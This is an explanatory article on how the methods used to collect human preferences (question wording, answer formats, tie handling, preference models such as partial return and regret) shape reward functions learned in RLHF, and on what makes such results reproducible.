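# How preference elicitation methods affect learned reward functions, and what makes the results reproducible

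## Reward learning and what it means to reproduce a result

Reward learning estimates a reward function from people's judgements or behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each output of a machine-learning system, or to each stretch of its behaviour, with higher numbers for better ones. Reinforcement learning, a family of training methods, then adjusts the system to increase these numbers. The reward function for a board game is easy to write by hand, with one point for a win and none for a loss, but other goals are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to calculate the reward from the robot's sensors. People can still tell a good result from a bad one, so researchers collect their judgements and fit a reward function to them.

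Preference elicitation means obtaining such judgements from people, called annotators. The elicitation protocol is everything that determines how a judgement is made: recruitment, training, instructions, interface, question, answer format, pay and the rules for excluding answers. Because the reward function is estimated from the answers, changing the protocol can change the function even if the annotators still want the same things. The function can also differ when a second team follows the same protocol. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) warns that published results in this field are often noisy and hard to reproduce across settings. He advises readers to consult several papers on a topic before treating any one result as settled.

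### From a judgement to a reward function

In summarization, for example, an annotator reads a post from an internet forum and two summaries of it, then picks the better summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered 64,832 of these comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They then trained a reward model, which takes a post and one summary and outputs a single score. The model is a language model with a small final layer added to produce the score.

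The annotators never supplied a score, only a choice. To get from choices to scores a team needs a preference model, an assumed rule that turns hidden rewards into the probability of each answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, though some teams modify or replace it. If r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

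where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead.

Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison it is

loss = −( μ(A) log P(A chosen) + μ(B) log P(B chosen) ),

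where log is the natural logarithm and μ records the answer. A choice of A gives μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0. Christiano and colleagues also let annotators mark two options as equally good, which they recorded as one half each, and dropped any pair that an annotator could not compare.

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 73 times in 100. Three answers are possible:

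| Answer | Loss | Effect of the answer on the gap between the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | −log 0.73 = 0.31 | widens it, with a pull of 0.27 |
| B is better | −log 0.27 = 1.31 | narrows it, with a pull of 0.73 |
| Equally good | average of the two = 0.81 | narrows it, with a pull of 0.23 |

The pull is the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. At a gap of 1, an answer that contradicts the prediction moves the fit nearly three times as far as one that confirms it. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the pulls in the two directions cancel and the gap stays at 1. If only 60 choose A, the gap falls to about 0.41.

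The size of a learned reward difference reflects how often people chose one output over the other, not necessarily how much better they thought it was. If a confusing interface causes annotators to make more mistakes, the learned gap between two summaries will shrink even if the annotators' opinions of them stay the same.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same answers as rewards of 2 and 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore conclude in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. The zero point is a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set theirs by shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. Because raw scores from two studies have no common zero point, researchers comparing the reward functions have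 to use differences or rankings.

The last stage is to train a system against the reward model. The system writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left unchecked, it can push the system towards odd outputs that score well only because the reward model never had comparable examples to learn from. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this with a penalty, so that the quantity they maximised was

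R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here x is the post, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. π is the summary's probability under the system being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the original system. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as the trained system becomes more likely to produce summaries that the original would rarely have produced.

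### From video clips to language models

Lambert traces learning from human ratings and rankings to TAMER, an early method in which people scored an agent's actions one after another. Christiano and colleagues credit work from 2012 and 2014 with the same basic approach as theirs. That earlier work covered small problems with hand-coded features, and their 2017 experiments extended the approach to deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. Annotators watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose between them, usually within three to five seconds. About 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per game were enough for substantial learning on most tasks, although the system never had access to the true score.

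Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Annotators picked the best of four texts. With 5,000 answers, the model learned to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. With 60,000, it learned to summarise, mostly by copying whole sentences from the source. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the researchers suspected that some annotators treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers also called it "perilous" to have the same pool of annotators provide the training data and judge the results, since a good score then shows only that training has fitted that pool's answers.

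The comparisons of forum summaries followed in 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then built InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs. People preferred the answers of the resulting system, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers wrote that the training had fitted the system to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and themselves, and they made no claim about human values at large.

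OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Since then the procedure has become one stage among several. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. For mathematics and code, many now base rewards on whether a program verifies the answer. Lambert still considers RLHF central to the preference stage, where no program can check the answer.

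### Four ways to repeat a study

"Reproduces" can mean several things when applied to a result. The distinctions matter for learned rewards because the experiments depend on both people and computers. Four terms distinguish these meanings.

| Kind of repetition | Judgements | Code | Protocol, population, task and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | original | original | original |
| Reimplementation | original | newly written | original |
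| Re-collection | new | usually original | original |
| Extension test | often new | original or new | at least one deliberately changed |

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) uses coarser terms. It defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, which amounts to a successful rerun. It defines replicability as consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data, which corresponds to re-collection. Its notion of generalizability is close to what an extension test examines. Running new code on old data counts as neither reproducibility nor replicability under these definitions, although it is a common way to check machine learning papers.

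A hypothetical study shows how the four differ. A team wants to know whether choices or ratings produce a better reward model for forum summaries. One group of twenty annotators chooses the better summary in each of 10,000 pairs. A second group of twenty rates each summary in the same pairs from 1 to 7, and the team's code turns the ratings into choices. The team fits one reward model to each set of answers and tests both on 1,000 new pairs that a separate panel has judged. The model trained on choices scores the panel's favourite higher in 72 per cent of the pairs, and the model trained on ratings does so in 68 per cent. The team concludes that choices work better and publishes its data, its code and a description of the protocol.

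A second team that downloads the files and runs them should get 72 and 68, or figures very near them, since training involves some random steps. For such steps, the National Academies want authors to share the intermediate results and outputs too. If the figures are far off, the problem is in the records or the computation, not the annotators, whose answers have not changed. Allison (2019), in a presentation on the academies' work, lists inadequate record keeping, opaque reporting, obsolete digital files and mistakes by the people attempting the repetition among the usual causes. Even a successful rerun is weak support for the conclusion, because it repeats any error in the code.

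In a reimplementation, the second team keeps the published judgements but writes its own programs from the description. Suppose the ratings result rises from 68 to 72 and the advantage of choices disappears. The finding then depended on some detail of the original code. Perhaps the original program discarded every pair in which both summaries received the same rating, while the new one counts such pairs as ties. In that case, the original team attributed to ratings themselves a difference that came from how its program handled ties.

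In re-collection, the second team recruits forty new annotators from the same source, gives them the same instructions and has them judge the pairs again. Chance plays a larger part, so the standard for success must be looser. A percentage near 70 on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points from the choice of pairs alone. If the new study also uses new test pairs and finds 70 against 69, the result hardly contradicts the old one, but it suggests that the original four-point difference was an overestimate.

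A clear reversal would be more serious. It could mean that the first team had an unusual set of annotators, or that something outside the written protocol had shaped the answers. For example, Stiennon and colleagues answered their annotators' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback, so a later team with only the written instructions would be running a different protocol without knowing it.

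An extension test deliberately changes part of the original study, for example by using news articles instead of forum posts or recruiting annotators from another country. If choices no longer beat ratings on news articles, the original finding still holds for forum posts, and the test has identified a limit to it. Stiennon and colleagues ran such a test on their own system. They trained it on forum posts, gave it news articles, and found its summaries nearly as good as the human-written ones.

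According to the National Academies, some scientists welcome a failed confirmation as a precursor to discovery, while others fear it as a symptom of poor rigour. Which reaction is apt depends largely on the kind of repetition that failed. A failed rerun of the imagined study would be almost entirely bad news, whereas a failed extension test is a normal part of progress. The order of the attempts also matters, because if a re-collection fails before anyone has rerun the original, the cause could be the annotators or the code, and the money spent on annotation has produced a result that no one can interpret. A rerun takes some computing time and is worth doing before paying forty annotators.

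### What a single demonstration establishes

Many well-known results in this field are proofs of concept, meaning that researchers have shown them once, under conditions of their own choosing. Such results establish that an effect can occur, but not how reliably it does.

In the best-known example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons and no hand-written reward. They made the comparisons themselves in under an hour. The demonstration shows that so little feedback can be enough to teach such a movement, even if later attempts fail. It does not show how often repeat attempts would succeed, whether an annotator who had not designed the method would do as well, or whether 900 comparisons would usually be enough.

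The same caution applies to the other human-feedback results in that paper. Its simulated-annotator curves are averages over three or five training runs, but each curve from real people comes from a single run. On one robot task, progress is irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. On another, a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers produced better performance than simulated answers based on the true reward. The paper says this was "apparently" because annotators were asked to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. If that is right, a single line of instructions improved on the official reward function. One run is not enough to establish this, but it justifies an experiment with several runs with the instruction and several without it.

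Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in their work on language models. They omitted error bars from one set of human evaluations because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs. Lacking that estimate does little harm to a claim that something is possible. But claims about elicitation methods are usually comparative, such as "choices give a better reward function than ratings", and a single run of each method cannot separate the method's effect from random variation between runs.

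Chance and the team's choice of method can both affect the result at any stage. The team words the question, selects the outputs that annotators will compare and sets the answer format. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert counts the number of points on a scale and the option of a tie among the choices that change the data. Annotators differ from one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The judgements are also only a sample of those the team could have collected. When the team fits the reward function, the result can depend on the code, its settings and the seed, which is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In some newer work, a language model writes the labels or the reward function itself, so the choice of model and the wording of its prompt can matter too.

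## The question annotators are asked

Christiano and colleagues told annotators what to value when they instructed them to favour clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright. The wording of a question can also change how people turn their values into an answer. When asked which of two clips is better, one annotator may add up the gains and losses visible in each, while another may consider what state the robot ends up in and whether its moves were sensible. They can therefore choose different clips even if they agree on the value of every outcome.

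The recorded choices do not show which rule an annotator used. The fitting program infers rewards from those choices using a preference model that its designers assumed, so if annotators followed a different rule, the mismatch causes errors in the learned rewards. Most of the experiments described here use grid worlds, simple simulated maps on which a vehicle moves one square at a time. The researchers choose the true reward function, teach it to the annotators, and then check how much of it they can recover from the annotators' choices.

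### Three ways to score a stretch of behaviour

A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, made up of a series of situations (states) and the action taken in each. Let r_t be the reward at step t. V\*(s) is the total reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible, and Q\*(s, a) is the same quantity if it first takes action a. Three statistics for a segment are then

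partial return = Σ r_t

regret = Σ [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

change in expected return = Σ r_t + V\*(end state) − V\*(start state),

where each sum runs over the steps of the segment. Partial return counts only what happened during the segment. Regret measures how far the actions fell short of the best available ones, so a segment of perfect decisions has a regret of 0. Change in expected return measures how much better or worse the agent's prospects became, including what it has already collected.

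Each statistic gives a preference model when it takes the place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( partial return of A − partial return of B )

P(A chosen over B) = σ( regret of B − regret of A )

P(A chosen over B) = σ( change for A − change for B ).

The usual choice is partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes regret instead. In its example, one car is speeding towards a wall but has lost nothing yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car, but Knox and colleagues suspect most people would favour the second.

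A numerical example illustrates the difference. A delivery van starts 5 moves from its goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 50, and each of two coins on the map gives 1 the first time the van collects it. The coins lie off every shortest path. A detour on a grid adds at least two moves, so the coins can at most offset the extra moves, and the highest possible total reward from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. In segment L, the van takes 3 moves, collects both coins and ends 6 moves from the goal. In segment R, it takes 3 moves straight towards the goal.

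| | Segment L | Segment R |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best return still to come | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible total | 43 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 43 = 2 | 45 − 45 = 0 |
| Chance of being chosen, by partial return | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Under the same reward function, people choose L either 88 or 12 times in 100, depending on how they read the question.

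In this example the change in expected return is −2 for L and 0 for R, which is regret with the sign reversed. This is always true when each action has a fixed result, so the two measures then make the same predictions. They can differ when results depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble returns 0.5 on average, so accepting it is the better decision and has zero regret even when it loses. The change in expected return is 10.5 after a win and −10.5 after a loss, because it includes the effect of luck.

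### What the wrong model does to the reward

Suppose the van's annotators answer by regret, the learner assumes partial return, and only the value of a coin is unknown. The annotators choose L 12 times in 100, so the learner infers that L's partial return is 2 lower than R's. Both segments contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so the difference must come from the coins. If a coin is worth c, then 2c = −2, and the learner concludes that c = −1 when the true value is 1.

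In the reverse case, the annotators answer by partial return and choose L 88 times in 100, while the learner assumes regret. The learner infers that L's best possible total is 2 higher than R's. R's total is 45 and L's is −3 + 2c + 44, so it estimates c = 3. An agent trained on this value would choose L over R, although L's true total is 2 lower.

The penalty of −1 does no harm on this map, since an agent that avoids coins drives straight to the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of error more generally. When people answer by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it learns the optimal advantage function, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will therefore still behave well, which may be why the partial-return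 assumption often works even where it describes people poorly. But the function misrepresents what people value, and it can mislead an agent on a different map. For example, if a coin lay on one of two equally short routes, the van would take the other one.

Partial return has a further weakness even when annotators follow it exactly. Adding a constant to the reward for every move changes no answer about two segments of equal length, because only the difference between their returns counts, but it may change the best behaviour completely. Knox and colleagues point out that if a reward of −1 per move becomes +1, the agent does best by never reaching the goal and collecting reward forever. To rule this out, the data must include pairs in which one segment ends sooner than the other, so that the constant does not cancel.

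Knox and colleagues prove that regret avoids this problem, because regret-based answers determine which behaviour is best if they are unlimited and cover every possible pair. For partial return they give counterexamples, including the gamble above. An annotator who always picks the higher partial return ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. The gamble is worth taking at 11 but not at 9, so these answers are not enough to determine whether to take it.

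### Which model fits people's answers

These proofs show which answers would be most informative. To find out which answers people actually give, Knox and colleagues recruited online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned to drive a van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gained 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by small amounts. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

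Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond roughly to giving the actual answers a probability of 57, 54 and 50 per cent, so regret is still a weak description of them. People also took account of what a segment led to, and among pairs with the same gap in partial return, they tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more.

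The advantage extended to the learned rewards, mainly when data were scarce. The researchers scored the resulting behaviour on a scale where 0 means random moves and 1 means the best possible, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. Both models always passed this mark with large training sets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones.

The choice of pairs also mattered. The researchers gathered a second batch of answers solely to help the partial-return model, and without it that model led to behaviour worse than random moves. A practical drawback of regret is that the fitting program must estimate the best future return under every reward function it considers. This was manageable for a small grid and a reward function with six adjustable numbers, but the study did not try it with deep neural networks.

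### Getting people to follow the model

A team can also keep its preference model and try to change how annotators answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which they later revised and extended. They aimed to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves, though some may regard this as manipulation. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards one preference model. They then checked whether the answers fitted that model better and whether the learned reward function improved.

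In the first experiment, every participant answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw the partial return of each segment. Another saw each segment's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two totals used to calculate it. The control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the figures. The experiment is a proof of concept, since a real project could not display these figures without already having the reward function it is trying to learn.

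The second experiment replaced the display with training. Participants learned to calculate either partial return, called the "score so far", or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two paths from the same starting point the same way regret does. They worked through an example, practised with feedback and learned which considerations to ignore. The researchers then asked them "which path has the highest score so far?" or "which path has the highest biggest possible final score", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The result therefore combines the effects of the training and the question. The question alone might have produced part of the shift towards partial return, because the control group had also learned what the score so far meant.

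A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new setting. People trained on the delivery map then judged a spaceship's moves on another map with different rewards.

The fourth experiment changed only the question:

| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

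The researchers had drafted several candidate questions and voted on which to use. A final experiment added chance to the delivery map, with tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Regret and change in expected return differ under these conditions, so each had its own group. The regret and control groups kept their questions, and the group for change in expected return was asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

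The next table gives the main results. The percentages are the share of answers that matched the option the target model ranks highest, and the last column compares the learned reward function with the one learned from the control group's answers.

| Experiment | Target model | People (target / control) | Matching answers (control → target) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | better |
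| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | better |
| Training, new map | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | better |
| Training, new map | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | better |
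| Question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | better |
| Question, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | mixed |

In all four experiments without chance, the control group's preferences matched regret more often than partial return. This supports the earlier finding of Knox and colleagues with new participants, though the same research group ran both studies on similar tasks. It also means that preferences could shift further towards partial return than towards regret. The reworded question produced a statistically significant shift towards partial return but not towards regret.

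The effect of training people to use regret did not carry over to the new map, which the researchers attribute to mental effort. On a seven-point scale, participants trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, against 1.2 for those trained on partial return. They also felt less able to calculate their statistic (4.6 against 6.0), though they agreed more with the rule (6.6 against 4.8). The training may also have had little room to improve results, since the control group already matched regret 73 per cent of the time.

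Partial-return training on the original map, by contrast, made the learned reward function worse, even though people followed the rule. The likely cause is the constant that partial return cannot determine. For this experiment, the researchers had mostly used random segments, without the hand-picked pairs that had helped in the earlier study. To test the explanation, they added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one van reached the goal early and the other did not. Learning with partial return then improved for every group and every size of training set. Closer agreement with a preference model therefore does not guarantee a better reward function if the pairs leave part of it undetermined. The paper's conclusion that all the training led to better reward functions contradicts its summary table.

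On the map with tunnels, neither question significantly shifted answers towards its intended model. Asking which path people would prefer "to start with" instead shifted answers significantly towards regret. A team using that question could have collected a different kind of answer than it intended without noticing. However, the researchers had not predicted this effect and found it while checking several combinations of question and model, so it needs a new test.

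### How much weight ten people can bear

Except in the experiment with figures on screen, these comparisons involve 9 or 10 people per group. But the sample size in the statistical tests is the number of labels, and each group supplied more than 400. The tests, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe in their appendices, don't account for the tendency of one person's labels to resemble each other, so the published p-values probably overstate the evidence.

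In a group of ten, each person supplies about a tenth of the answers, so replacing one participant can change the group's percentage by at most about 10 points. The shifts of 22 and 26 points after partial-return training must therefore reflect at least three people, and probably more. The 10-point shift from the reworded question is less certain, because one or two unusual participants in a group of nine could produce it. The same is true of the 7-point shift after regret training.

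Exclusions add to the uncertainty. The researchers replaced participants who failed the comprehension checks, which came after the training. In the training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. Such uneven losses may leave groups that differ in ability or patience, even though random assignment made them comparable at the start. In the question experiment, 33 of 60 people failed the checks. The number for the experiment with figures on screen is unknown because the team lost the excluded data.

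The evidence about learned rewards is weaker still. The researchers compared success-rate curves by eye, without a statistical test, and their ten seeds only divided the same answers into different training sets. After regret training on the new map, the reward function improved even though the answers fitted regret no better than before, so the improvement must have had another cause, possibly chance. In the experiment with figures on screen, the groups judged different mixtures of pairs. The pairs that help partial return made up about 46 per cent of the partial-return group's data and 21 per cent of the control group's, which may explain some of the display's apparent benefit.

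Some of the reported statistics disagree. For partial-return training on the new map, the summary table gives p < 0.01 for the rise in matching answers, while an appendix gives p = 0.049. Neither fits the percentages well, since a rise of 26 points over nearly 500 labels per group would normally give a far smaller value. For the regret question, the summary table shows a slight rise in matching answers, but the appendix shows a slight fall. The team has released its code and data, so a rerun could settle these points, and anyone could repeat the analysis with one figure per person. Testing whether the reworded question works would require collecting new data from many more people.

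### Beliefs about the agent

Regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly once the segment ends. Annotators may have a less flattering opinion of it. A short drive along a cliff edge is the better route for a perfect driver and a poor one for a driver who wobbles, so whether an annotator should prefer it depends on who will be driving. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) build this into a preference model. They replace the optimal advantage of each action with its advantage under the behaviour that the annotator expects from the trained agent:

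P(A chosen over B) = σ( α [ Σ_A γ^t A_belief(s_t, a_t) − Σ_B γ^t A_belief(s_t, a_t) ] ).

Here A_belief is the value of an action minus the value of the state, assuming the agent then behaves as the annotator expects. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, and α sets how consistently people choose the better segment.

To test whether beliefs affect answers, the researchers showed people a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks, 146 of 259 people remained, and the researchers evened out the groups to 46 people each.

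People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Dandekar and colleagues averaged each person's answers before testing, so the sample size was the number of people, not the number of labels. However, they discarded every answer given with less than extreme confidence. A reanalysis with all the answers would show how much the result depends on that choice.

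The crash video might also have made people more careful about driving in general, without changing their view of this car. The researchers addressed this by asking participants which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rated the replies of those who had seen the crash as expressing more concern about safety. This suggests that their view of the car had changed, but greater caution in general could have produced similar replies.

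A simulation on a grid with cliffs tested how an annotator's wrong beliefs about the agent affect training. The agent made a set fraction of its moves at random, and the simulated annotator assumed a fraction that could be right or wrong. When no moves were random, the correct belief gave an average return of 7.92, and assuming that half were random gave 3.47. When half the moves were random, the correct belief gave −7.36, and assuming no random moves gave −8.45. Correct beliefs were usually best, but when one tenth of the moves were random, assuming no random moves gave 3.11 and the correct belief gave 1.47.

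Before annotators judge, researchers should tell them about the agent's known limitations or show them representative recordings of its current behaviour. Otherwise, annotators' beliefs about the agent can still affect their answers, which makes the answers hard for a second team to reproduce. That team's annotators may answer the same question differently if they have seen a different demonstration or read about a crash in the news.

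### Single responses from language models

All of these experiments concern behaviour that unfolds over several steps. In the usual comparison for language models, an annotator reads two complete responses to the same prompt. If nothing follows, the starting point is the same for both and neither response has any future value. The start value cancels, and

regret of B − regret of A = r(A) − r(B).

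Partial return, regret and change in expected return then predict the same answers, so asking about "immediate outcomes" rather than "better decision-making" cannot steer annotators toward one of these models over another. The percentages in the table above therefore do not estimate the effect of question wording on comparisons of chatbot responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also say that single-step decisions largely remove the differences between the models, and they expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks.

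The equality holds only if the exchange ends there. If a user asks for help with a tax form, one response might guess the missing details and fill in the form, while another asks two short questions first. An annotator who judges what the response has delivered so far may prefer the guess, while one who considers where the conversation is heading may prefer the questions. Knox and colleagues note that under partial return, comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor. Developers therefore have to choose how much later turns should count. Agents that carry out long tasks are even more like the van, because their annotators may see only part of a task and have to guess how the rest would go.

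Annotators' beliefs about the system could also matter for language models. An annotator who expects a model to make arithmetic mistakes might prefer a response that leaves the calculation to a spreadsheet. The driving study makes this plausible but did not test it. Wording can also affect judgements of single responses in a simpler way, by changing which quality people judge, as the instructions in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation study may have done.

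## The form of the answer: choices, ratings and ties

Suppose an annotator reads two chatbot answers, finds both mediocre and thinks A is slightly better than B. If the form offers only A and B, she picks A. If it asks for a score out of 5 for each answer, she may give both a 3. If it includes a box for "about the same", she may tick that. Her opinion is the same each time, but only the first form records a preference for A.

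### What each format keeps and loses

| Format | What it records | What it discards | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Which output is better | How much better, and whether either is good | Bradley–Terry |
| Graded preference | Which is better, and roughly by how much | Whether either is good | Bradley–Terry, sometimes with a margin or weight |
| Absolute rating | A score for each output | Small differences between outputs with the same score | Squared error |
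| Ranking of several | Their order | The size of the gaps | Bradley–Terry on every pair, or Plackett–Luce |
| Best and worst of several | The two extremes | The order of the rest | Bradley–Terry on the implied pairs |
| Tie or "can't tell" | No clear preference | The reason for it | Half a win each, a model with ties, or none |

For a choice, the loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. Choices don't record how strong a preference is, which matters most when a team has to trade one prompt against another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt but loses on two others for minor reasons. If each choice counts equally, it loses two to one. They prove that no algorithm trained only on choices can always find the better model, because two people who agree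 on every pair but weigh the prompts differently supply identical data. How often people choose an output is a poor measure of strength here, since nearly everyone would reject an obvious spelling mistake as well as the medical error.

Graded preferences add a rough measure of strength. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without one that Anthropic used in early work. Anthropic reduced the eight points to a plain choice before training, so the reward model never received the extra detail. Two other losses retain it. If m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", then

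margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ).

The scaled loss counts "much better" as three ordinary choices, while the margin loss treats it as a reward gap of at least 3. At a gap of 1, both have a gradient about three times as large as the plain loss. At a gap of 3, the scaled loss's gradient is only 0.14, while the margin loss's is still 0.5. Both losses change what the learned reward means. For example, if 70 annotators call A much better and 30 call B slightly better, the plain loss gives a gap of 0.85 and the scaled loss gives 1.95.

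*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts an annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, for example by how quickly the annotator answered, and fits reward gaps that follow the same order. This avoids assigning a number to "much better".

With ratings, the reward model predicts the score itself. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots are a two-point rating scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) rescales ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and minimises (σ(r) − rating)², so a rating of 5 becomes a target of 0.67. Ratings fix the zero point that choices leave open, so a team can discard every output below a given score. However, people use scales unevenly. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of simulated robots. They did not generally find rating difficult, but some put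 only one example in certain rating classes.

A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and InstructGPT's developers trained on every pair. The Plackett–Luce model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the outputs and then the best of those left:

P(A, then B, then C) = [ exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B) + exp r(C)) ] × [ exp r(B) / (exp r(B) + exp r(C)) ].

With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

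When annotators pick only the best and worst of four items, they order five of the six pairs, leaving out only the middle two items' order relative to each other. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) scores each item by subtracting the number of times it was picked as worst from the number of times it was picked as best, then dividing by its number of appearances. That study scored historical texts and did not train a reward model, but a team could use the five pairs in the Bradley–Terry loss to train one.

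### What to do with a tie

Bansal and colleagues drop ties before training on choices. Christiano and colleagues counted them as half a win for each side, and according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), Nakano and colleagues did the same. A third approach extends the preference model with a constant k, which is greater than 1 and makes ties more likely as it grows:

P(A chosen) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + k exp r(B))

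P(B chosen) = exp r(B) / (exp r(B) + k exp r(A)).

The remaining probability belongs to the tie. Suppose 100 people judge one pair, and 45 choose A, 15 choose B and 40 call it a tie. The learned gap depends on how the team handles the 40:

| Treatment of ties | Learned gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.10 |
| Half a win each | 0.62 |
| Modelled, with k estimated from the answers | 0.77 |
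| Modelled, with k fixed at 5 | 1.17 |

The largest figure for the gap is nearly twice the smallest, although both come from the same answers. A second team that has the data but not the rule for ties could therefore fail to reproduce the reward function.

In practice most pairs have only a few judgements, so dropping a tie often removes the pair from the data, and the reward gap between its two items must then be inferred from other pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video with k fixed at 5, reports that the plain Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable gaps. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but its experiments included no ties from human annotators.

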